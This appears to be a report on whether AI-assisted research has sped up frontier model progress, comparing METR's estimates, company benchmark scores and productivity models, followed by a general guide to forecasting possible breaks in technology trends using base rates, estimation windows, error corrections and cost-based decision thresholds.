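In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for why METR's estimate is higher for Anthropic than for all developers. On the public ECI, the industry's acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models and took the lead. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their growth rate roughly doubled, and Anthropic then caught up. On this view, each company's pace has doubled once, at different dates, and the second break may have occurred simply because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

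An invented example shows how this affects the estimates. Suppose OpenAI's scores grow by 7 points a year until late 2024 and by 14 afterwards, while Anthropic's grow by 8 until late 2025 and by 16 afterwards. From late 2024, while OpenAI leads, the industry record rises by 14 points a year. Once Anthropic takes the lead, the record rises by 16 points a year, which is only 14% faster, even though Anthropic's own pace has doubled.

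The combined revenue of several companies can also accelerate when no single company's growth does, because the faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd made this point in May 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased. If OpenAI starts with 80% of the two companies' revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic grows 10-fold, their total grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third.

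Considerable evidence supports nostalgebraist's account. The ECI record rose at the same rate in the year before GPT-5 as in the ten months after it. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate as one reason its estimate of the acceleration might be too high, and it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Progress can also double its pace without much help from AI, as it did in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain the break.

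However, Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. If reinforcement learning caused the break that autumn, the scale or quality of the training must have changed, since the method was already in use. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders cannot check its reasons.

A second speedup at OpenAI would count more clearly against nostalgebraist's account, and the newest scores may show one. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record. Epoch AI's fitted trend since September 2024, 14 points a year, would have put the record at about 167 or 168 by then.

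OpenAI's best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 174 for GPT-6.2 Astra fifteen months later, or 19 points a year. It had risen by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and at that rate GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored about 169. OpenAI's progress therefore appears to have sped up by a factor of 1.3 since GPT-5, close to METR's 1.4 for all developers.

That is only mild evidence for a second acceleration across the industry. The five-point gap is not much larger than the usual error in a single score. Two companies reaching the same score makes a fluke less likely, but both models took many of the same tests, so some errors could affect both. The period also ends with a record score, which tends to make growth look fast. In August, before these models came out, the record was two points below the trend.

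Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. If the November scores come from the new method and the earlier ones from the old, the change could account for part of the gap. Rescoring the 2025 and 2026 models with one method would show how much.

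### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the overall pace has doubled, an 80% share would mean that AI alone multiplied it by 1.7 or 1.8. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

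Anthropic's staff did not all agree on the cause. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes brought up hiring, one as the most important factor and the other as one of the top two. Another researcher favoured a different non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Shifting computing power from safety to capabilities work could also speed up progress without any help from AI. Before METR had reached any conclusion on this, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between the two.

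The public evidence on AI's contribution is mostly about how much faster people work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models. Under all of them, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. The gain was much smaller than eightfold because writing code is only part of the job. AI may write longer code for the same task, however, and others at METR disagreed with the analysis.

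In an informal poll at Anthropic in April, staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic did not think this was enough to double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would require productivity gains about ten times as large.

Other researchers think a much smaller gain would be enough. Cotra starts from the fact that AI progress combines growth in training compute with better methods. If compute grows at an unchanged rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Write *g*<sub>C</sub> for the part of the old growth rate that came from training compute and *g*<sub>A</sub> for the part that came from better methods. Methods must then improve faster by a factor of

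$$m = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

If compute previously contributed half as much as better methods, *m* is 2.5, and if it contributed equally, *m* is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for a smaller speedup or one that comes only partly from AI.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so with the same computing power, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. To find methods two to three times as fast, people would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that people would have to work ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times from their internal models.

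Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made a similar calculation in April and concluded that a fourfold speedup of labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast. It estimated that the real speedup of labour was only about 1.55 times. The table extends the three estimates by assuming that the speedup of overall progress is a constant power of the speedup of labour.

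| Source | Labour speedup needed to double progress | Progress if labour is 4× as fast | Progress if labour is 12× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5.6× | 1.75× | 2.7× |
| Cotra | 10× | 1.5× | 2.1× |
| Anthropic in April | 40× | 1.3× | 1.6× |

If staff really work 12 times as fast, AI alone has more than doubled the pace of progress by the first two estimates, but not by Anthropic's. The answer therefore depends on how productive staff are and how much research depends on computing power. Self-reports are weak evidence of productivity, because people often misjudge how much AI helps them, and a gain on individual tasks may not speed up a whole project.

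Cotra's calculation is also not independent evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Cotra takes METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace and works out how much faster people must be working for that to be true. Someone who finds a tenfold speedup implausible could use the same calculation to argue that other causes must have played a larger part. The match with the staff's own estimate supports Cotra's view only as far as that estimate can be trusted.

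The timing suggests that the causes have changed. The AI models that helped with research in mid-2025 were much weaker than today's, and training a new model takes months, so AI is unlikely to explain a break in October 2025. This fits METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration and that AI now sustains most of it. But growth would then follow a single straight line only if AI's contribution grew about as fast as the other factors faded. It may be more natural to expect a series of increasingly steep slopes. This is close to dprkay's current guess that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast.

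### Could the acceleration compound?

If AI speeds up AI research, better models should speed it up further. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation of this process would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) within a year. Whether that would happen depends on how much more progress each further speedup requires.

Suppose AI now progresses at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time AI advances as much as it used to in two years. The next doubling takes about nine months, the one after it takes half as long, and so on, so in principle the pace would become infinite after about 17 months. If each doubling instead requires twice as much progress as the last, each takes about nine months, and progress keeps accelerating without the pace ever becoming infinite. If there is a limit to how much AI can help speed up progress, the pace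 levels off.

One year of AECI scores cannot distinguish these cases, because growth starts at about twice the old rate in all of them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore looks at each stage of the feedback loop. For the loop to work, better models have to add a lot of useful research labour, that labour has to produce more research despite limited computing power, and the research has to produce better models.

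Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage but only slightly strengthen the case for the second. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block almost any gain from extra labour, but the shortage could still become serious later. Many improvements may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers could not find them without more training compute. On the third stage, reinforcement learning contributed to the recent speedup by making progress easier, which suggests that a given amount of research now achieves somewhat more than Davidson had expected.

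METR reported no foreseeable bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. A slope change that AI caused would therefore be a reason to expect further acceleration, but would not prove it will happen.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update on the abilities that matter most for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. In METR's tests of public models, the length of the tasks that models can complete is still growing exponentially.

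A shorter doubling time for time horizons would be a sign of a second break, but exponential growth alone is not. The figures for the newest models are too uncertain to confirm a modest change in the doubling time. The update also covers only public models, while the case for a second acceleration at Anthropic relies partly on unreleased ones.

The models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to problems such as choosing a research direction, where success is unclear or takes a long time to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

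Anthropic had described a similar pattern in July, when it said that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgement. People can then become the bottleneck. If engineering takes 80% of a project's time and AI makes that work ten times as fast, the project finishes 3.6 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, the project would finish only five times as fast unless AI also sped up the rest.

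## How should a forecaster act when a break is suspected but unproven?

A forecaster who suspects a break can estimate how likely it is, then choose a forecast and a course of action to suit. Waiting for proof may take years, and reacting to every surprise will often be a mistake. The forecaster should start the estimate from how often technology trends break, before looking at the latest figure.

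### How often do technology trends jump?

The most ambitious count is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts kept expanding until 2020. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it was worth. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

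The group examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate in 20 trends, and to at least a century in 15. In 12 of the 38 trends (32%), a jump of a century or more was also a clear departure from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The best chess programs were never ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

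These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. AI Impacts calls its result a "loose upper bound". The size of a jump also depends on which curve the analyst extends. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes grew linearly or exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on the accelerating curve that fits the Royal Navy's largest ships.

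*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. It found "big" jumps in 12 of them, and its guess that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' strictest test implies that roughly 10% of technologies have such a jump. It estimated the chance of such a jump at about 1% a year for technologies that ever have one, and so about 0.1% a year for technologies in general. But these estimates are one person's judgements, based mostly on encyclopedia articles. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that the post classed as plausibly having big jumps, and had found jumps in only three.

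Both counts also concern enormous jumps. If a quantity doubles every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies it by about 145,000. Epoch AI's figures show a jump when reasoning models arrived, but it was equal to about nine months of progress, far too little for AI Impacts to count.

Changes in growth rate are closer to what most forecasters worry about. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate at least once. In 14 of the 15, one of these changes coincided with a jump. In 1987, for instance, a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4.

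Grace therefore suggests that a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The count is better evidence that changes in growth rate come with jumps than that jumps lead to faster growth. The 38 trends contained 88 jumps, so if only one jump in each of the 14 trends coincided with a new growth rate, that would be 16% of jumps. Some jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. It took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern, and nearly 4,000 years to build anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid.

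A forecaster should also start with a lower probability of a break for a broad measure with a long, steady history than for a single product feature. Features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while other measures averaged 0.7. Trends that had always looked steadily linear or exponential were about half as likely to contain a jump as those that had not.

### How large are ordinary forecast errors?

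Many surprises need no break to explain them. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates for their 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the five most recent yearly changes each time. If the cost of a technology follows a random walk with drift and *K* is the standard deviation of its yearly shocks, a forecast *h* years ahead from *m* years of changes has an error variance of

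$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term is the accumulated shocks described earlier. The second comes from misjudging the growth rate, and it grows faster because the same mistake recurs every year. Ten years ahead, the standard deviation of the error is about 5.5 times that of a single year's shock with five years of history, and 4.1 times with fifteen.

The squared errors in the data were about twice as large as this model predicts, because good years tend to cluster together, as do bad years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at most horizons. They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, so a miss that would be remarkable for a slowly improving technology may be ordinary for a fast one.

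Farmer and Lafond left in the clear trend breaks that some of the 53 cost series contain. The breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Error ranges from their method therefore already allow for some breaks, and a forecaster who widens them further for a suspected break partly counts the same risk twice.

Even so, the ranges are wide. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, yet the method gave a 5% chance that they would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. The sample may also make the method look better than it is, because it includes only technologies with a statistically significant record of improvement.

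### From a surprise to a probability

The index discussed earlier rises by 15 points a year, or by 30 after a break. Under the random walk in the earlier example, its monthly shocks add up to a yearly standard deviation of 5.2 points. Suppose the forecaster initially puts the chance of a break this year at 5%, or one break in twenty years. That is much higher than the rates for century-sized jumps, but a doubling of the growth rate is a much smaller event. US productivity growth has changed pace at a similar rate, about three times since 1970, though economists study it partly because of its breaks.

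The index then rises by 26.25 points, which is about eight times as likely after a break as without one. The odds of a break were 5 to 95, so they are now about 40 to 95, a probability of about 30%. Although the rise was much closer to 30 than to 15, the trend is probably still intact, because breaks are rare and a shock of about 11 points is possible.

If the forecaster weights the two growth rates by their probabilities, the forecast for next year is

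$$0.7 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 30 = 19.5$$

The result depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Chance of a break before the surprise | Chance after it | Weighted forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 16.1 |
| 5% | 30% | 19.4 |
| 20% | 67% | 25.0 |

(The middle forecast is 19.4 because the exact probability is 29.6%.) Two forecasters who agree about the data can therefore still disagree about the trend. They would do better to debate the base rate than the latest figure.

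### One number, a range or two scenarios?

The weighted forecast has the smallest average squared error, so it suits someone who needs a single number and especially wants to avoid large misses. It describes what will happen poorly, because it falls between the expected rise of 15 points without a break and 30 with one.

Over one year, noise makes it harder to see that the weighted forecast of 19.5 points is an unlikely outcome. The chance of a rise within 3 points of it is about 24%, compared with 31% for a rise within 3 points of 15, the forecast without a break. Over five years, the expected rise is 75 points without a break and 150 with one, and the weighted forecast is 97.5. The chance of a rise between 100 and 125 points is less than 2%. A company that builds a factory for 97.5 points of growth will almost certainly build the wrong size.

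An 80% range for the five-year rise runs from about 63 to 155 points. This shows how uncertain the forecast is, but readers would naturally assume that the middle of the range is most likely, when the rise is very unlikely to fall there. It is clearer to give a 70% chance of a rise of around 75 points and a 30% chance of one around 150. For next year, when the two possibilities overlap more, a range is usually enough.

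Forecasters rarely know what growth rate would follow a break. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 40 points a year, the gap between the forecasts with and without a break partly fills in, and a range becomes more useful again.

### Methods that do not require a verdict

A forecaster can also adapt to a possible break without deciding whether it has happened. Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year for eight years and then by 30 in each of the last two. The table shows what several methods forecast for next year, and how far each would miss if the break is real and if it is not.

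| Method | Forecast | Miss if growth stays at 30 | Miss if growth returns to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten years | 18.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Each year counts 20% less than the next | 21.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Average of the forecasts from the last one, two, three … ten years | 22.3 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Last three years only | 25.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Old forecast of 15 plus the latest error | 30.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

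No method does well in both cases, because each one that adapts faster to a real break also follows noise more closely.

Even a forecaster who knows the date of a break can be wrong to discard all the data before it, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Old data bias the estimate towards the old growth rate, but they also reduce the effect of noise. Suppose growth in the index had risen only from 15 to 19 points a year, two years ago. An estimate from those two years alone would have a typical error of 3.7 points. Adding the two years before the break reduces the error to 3.3, and even using all ten years gives 3.6.

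The best window depends on the size and date of the break, which the forecaster usually doesn't know, so it makes sense to average the forecasts from many windows. The newest observations appear in every window and so count most. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, studied this for random walks whose drift changes, which is a slope change in this report's terms. For all but the smallest breaks, averaging was more accurate than using a single window.

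### Adding the latest error

Economic forecasters often correct a model by adding its latest error to the next forecast. If the model was 3 points too low last quarter, they raise its forecast by 3 points. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, worked out when this helps. After a one-off shift in the level of the series, the latest error includes the whole shift, so adding it removes the bias. But the error also includes last quarter's noise, so the correction adds that noise to every later forecast.

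For a forecast one period ahead, with a shift of size δ and noise of standard deviation σ, the expected squared error is δ² + σ² without the correction and 2σ² with it. The correction lowers the expected squared error if the shift is larger than σ. Further ahead, the correction more than doubles the error variance. Averaging several recent errors reduces the noise in the correction, provided the shift happened before all of them.

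Clements and Hendry tested this on British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated a model on data up to 1979 and used it to forecast the years to early 1993, when the old relationship between the three no longer held. The table shows the typical error for hourly earnings, in per cent, calculated from their figures for bias and spread.

| Quarters ahead | Model alone | Plus latest error | Plus average of latest four errors |
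|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 9.0 |

Adding the latest error to three-year-ahead forecasts cut their bias by about two-thirds but more than tripled their spread, making them worse overall. A simpler model that only extrapolated recent changes had a typical error of 7.5% three years ahead.

Forecasters who model a technology as a random walk start from the latest value, so their forecast already includes any level shift. They only have to decide how much to change the growth rate, and the latest error is very noisy evidence for that decision.

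### Which method wins?

Eklund and colleagues compared these approaches, except the latest-error correction, with monitoring for a break. In their monitoring method, the forecaster assumes there is no break until a CUSUM test signals one, then waits five periods and gradually replaces the old model with one fitted to the new data.

In one set of simulations, the average of a series shifted after about 110 observations. If the series is a technology's yearly growth, this shift is a change in the slope of the technology's trend. The table shows each method's typical error as a ratio to that of a forecast using the whole history, so figures below 1 are improvements.

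| Method | No shift | Small shift (0.4) | Medium shift (0.8) | Large shift (1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Averaging over windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Latest 60 observations | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Latest 20 observations | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Weights that fall by 5% per observation | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Weights that fall by 10–30% | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

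Monitoring for breaks did no harm when nothing had changed, but it detected real breaks too late to capture most of the possible gain. The shortest window did best after a large shift but reduced accuracy by 9% when there was none. Averaging over windows lowered it by only 1% and still captured much of the gain.

Eklund and colleagues also tried the methods on 94 British and 97 American economic series. For Britain, averaging over windows reduced the typical error by 8% in the 1990s and 10% in the 2000s, while monitoring reduced it by 2–3%. For the United States, averaging increased the error by 3% in the earliest period, then reduced it by 1% and 5% in the two later ones. Tests on the full data found breaks in 33 of the British series but only 6 of the American ones, which fits these results. Weights that fell quickly with age raised the average error for the American series by 15–31%.

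These tests covered forecasts only one quarter ahead and used revised data, so their results may not carry over to long-range technology forecasts. One reason for caution is that, across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, forecasts became more accurate as they lengthened the history from four years to sixteen, the most they could test on a good number of series.

A long history is best when there is no reason to suspect a break. Once a forecaster suspects one, averaging over windows is a good default. Relying mainly on the newest data makes sense only when other evidence already points to a large break. Monitoring suits forecasters for whom changing the forecast is expensive, such as a company that would have to renegotiate contracts.

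### How sure does a forecaster need to be?

A conventional test at the 5% level limits false alarms, regardless of how much harm a late alarm would do. Eklund and colleagues point out that forecasters instead need to know whether there is enough evidence of a break to put the forecast in doubt.

Let *F* be the loss from acting when there is no break and *L* the loss from failing to act when there is one. If *p* is the probability of a break, acting has the lower expected loss when

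$$p > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

Suppose the forecaster's 30% applies to demand for a company's product. If the company reserves extra production capacity and there is no break, it loses \$2 million. If it doesn't reserve the capacity and the break is real, it loses \$10 million of sales. The threshold is 2/12, or 17%, so at 30% it should reserve the capacity. If it builds a new factory and there is no break, it loses \$40 million, and if it doesn't build one and the break is real, it loses \$60 million. That threshold is 40%, so the same 30% does not justify building.

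The company can also wait a year for the next index figure. Building now has an expected loss of \$28 million, and never building has an expected loss of \$18 million. Suppose a year's delay costs \$15 million if the break is real, and the company then builds only if the index has risen by more than 22.5 points, halfway between the two expected rises. This rule is wrong about 7% of the time, and the expected loss is about \$7.6 million. Waiting is valuable here because the next figure is informative and the delay is fairly cheap. If competitors would take the whole market within a year, the company would have to choose now.

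A forecaster who monitors a series every month can set the threshold of Page's CUSUM in the same way. As before, a threshold of *b* gives about one false alarm every *e*^*b* months and a delay of about *b*/*I* months, where *I* is the information per observation. If *h* is the chance of a break in any month and *D* is the cost of each month's delay, the expected cost is lowest when

$$b = \ln\left(\frac{F\,I}{h\,D}\right)$$

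For the index, *I* is about 0.35, and a 5% yearly chance of a break makes *h* about 0.004. If a false alarm costs \$2 million and each month of delay costs \$1 million, the best threshold is 5.1. This threshold gives one false alarm about every 14 years and detects a doubling of growth in about 15 months. If a false alarm costs \$20 million instead, the best threshold rises to 7.4 and the delay to about 21 months. A tenfold increase in the cost of false alarms therefore adds less than seven months to the delay, so rough cost estimates are usually good enough.

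### What to decide before the next figure arrives

People find it easy to explain a surprising figure after seeing it, and they tend to overreact to noise in stable series. Forecasters can guard against both by writing down in advance how they will interpret the next results.

The record should begin with the exact metric, the baseline forecast and the rule for a signal. Otherwise the forecaster may be tempted to switch to whichever measure has moved most, or to choose a starting date that makes the bend look sharper. The rule should cover the spread of the forecast errors as well as their average. Grundy and colleagues explain that a shift in the average error means the forecast has become biased, while a change in the spread means its error ranges are wrong.

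The forecaster should also record the price and the method of measurement at the start. If the price later changes, the baseline should include an estimate of the effect. If the method changes, the only safe comparison is to measure the same things with both the old and new methods.

The next step is to look for a mechanism, which can justify a higher probability of a break before the series moves. Grace gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly far enough. Anyone following both the speed and the range of aircraft could have seen the jump coming. A mechanism also helps the forecaster predict what happens next, in this case further gains at the pace of aircraft rather than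 ships.

Other series can strengthen or weaken the case. If the data in a second series are three times as likely under a break as without one, and their noise is unrelated to the first series, the combined evidence in the earlier example becomes 24 times as likely under a break instead of eight, and the probability of a break rises from 30% to 56%. If both series depend on the same survey or the same few products, the second adds much less.

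Finally, the forecaster should state which result would reverse the judgement. For the index, another rise of 26.25 points would increase the probability of a break from 30% to 77%. A rise of 22.5 points would leave the probability unchanged, and a rise of 18.75 points would bring it back to 5%.

A forecaster watching US oil output in 2012 might have written the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
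| Metric | Average US crude oil output for each calendar year |
| Baseline | The EIA's 2012 projection of 6.1 million barrels a day in 2015 |
| Signal | Output above 6.4 million barrels a day in two consecutive years before 2015 |
| Price | Record the oil price and adjust the baseline if it changes |
| Mechanism | Companies can apply horizontal drilling and fracturing to much more tight rock |
| Other series | Natural gas output and the initial output of new oil wells |
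| Reversal | Output falls for two years while the oil price is no lower than in 2012 |

Output averaged 6.5 million barrels a day in 2012 and 7.5 million in 2013, so the signal would have come once the 2013 figures were out. Output fell in 2016, but the oil price was then far below its 2012 level, so under the price condition the fall would not have counted as a reversal of the boom. Hindsight makes these entries look better than a real forecaster's would have been, especially in the choice of mechanism, but the price condition needed no hindsight.
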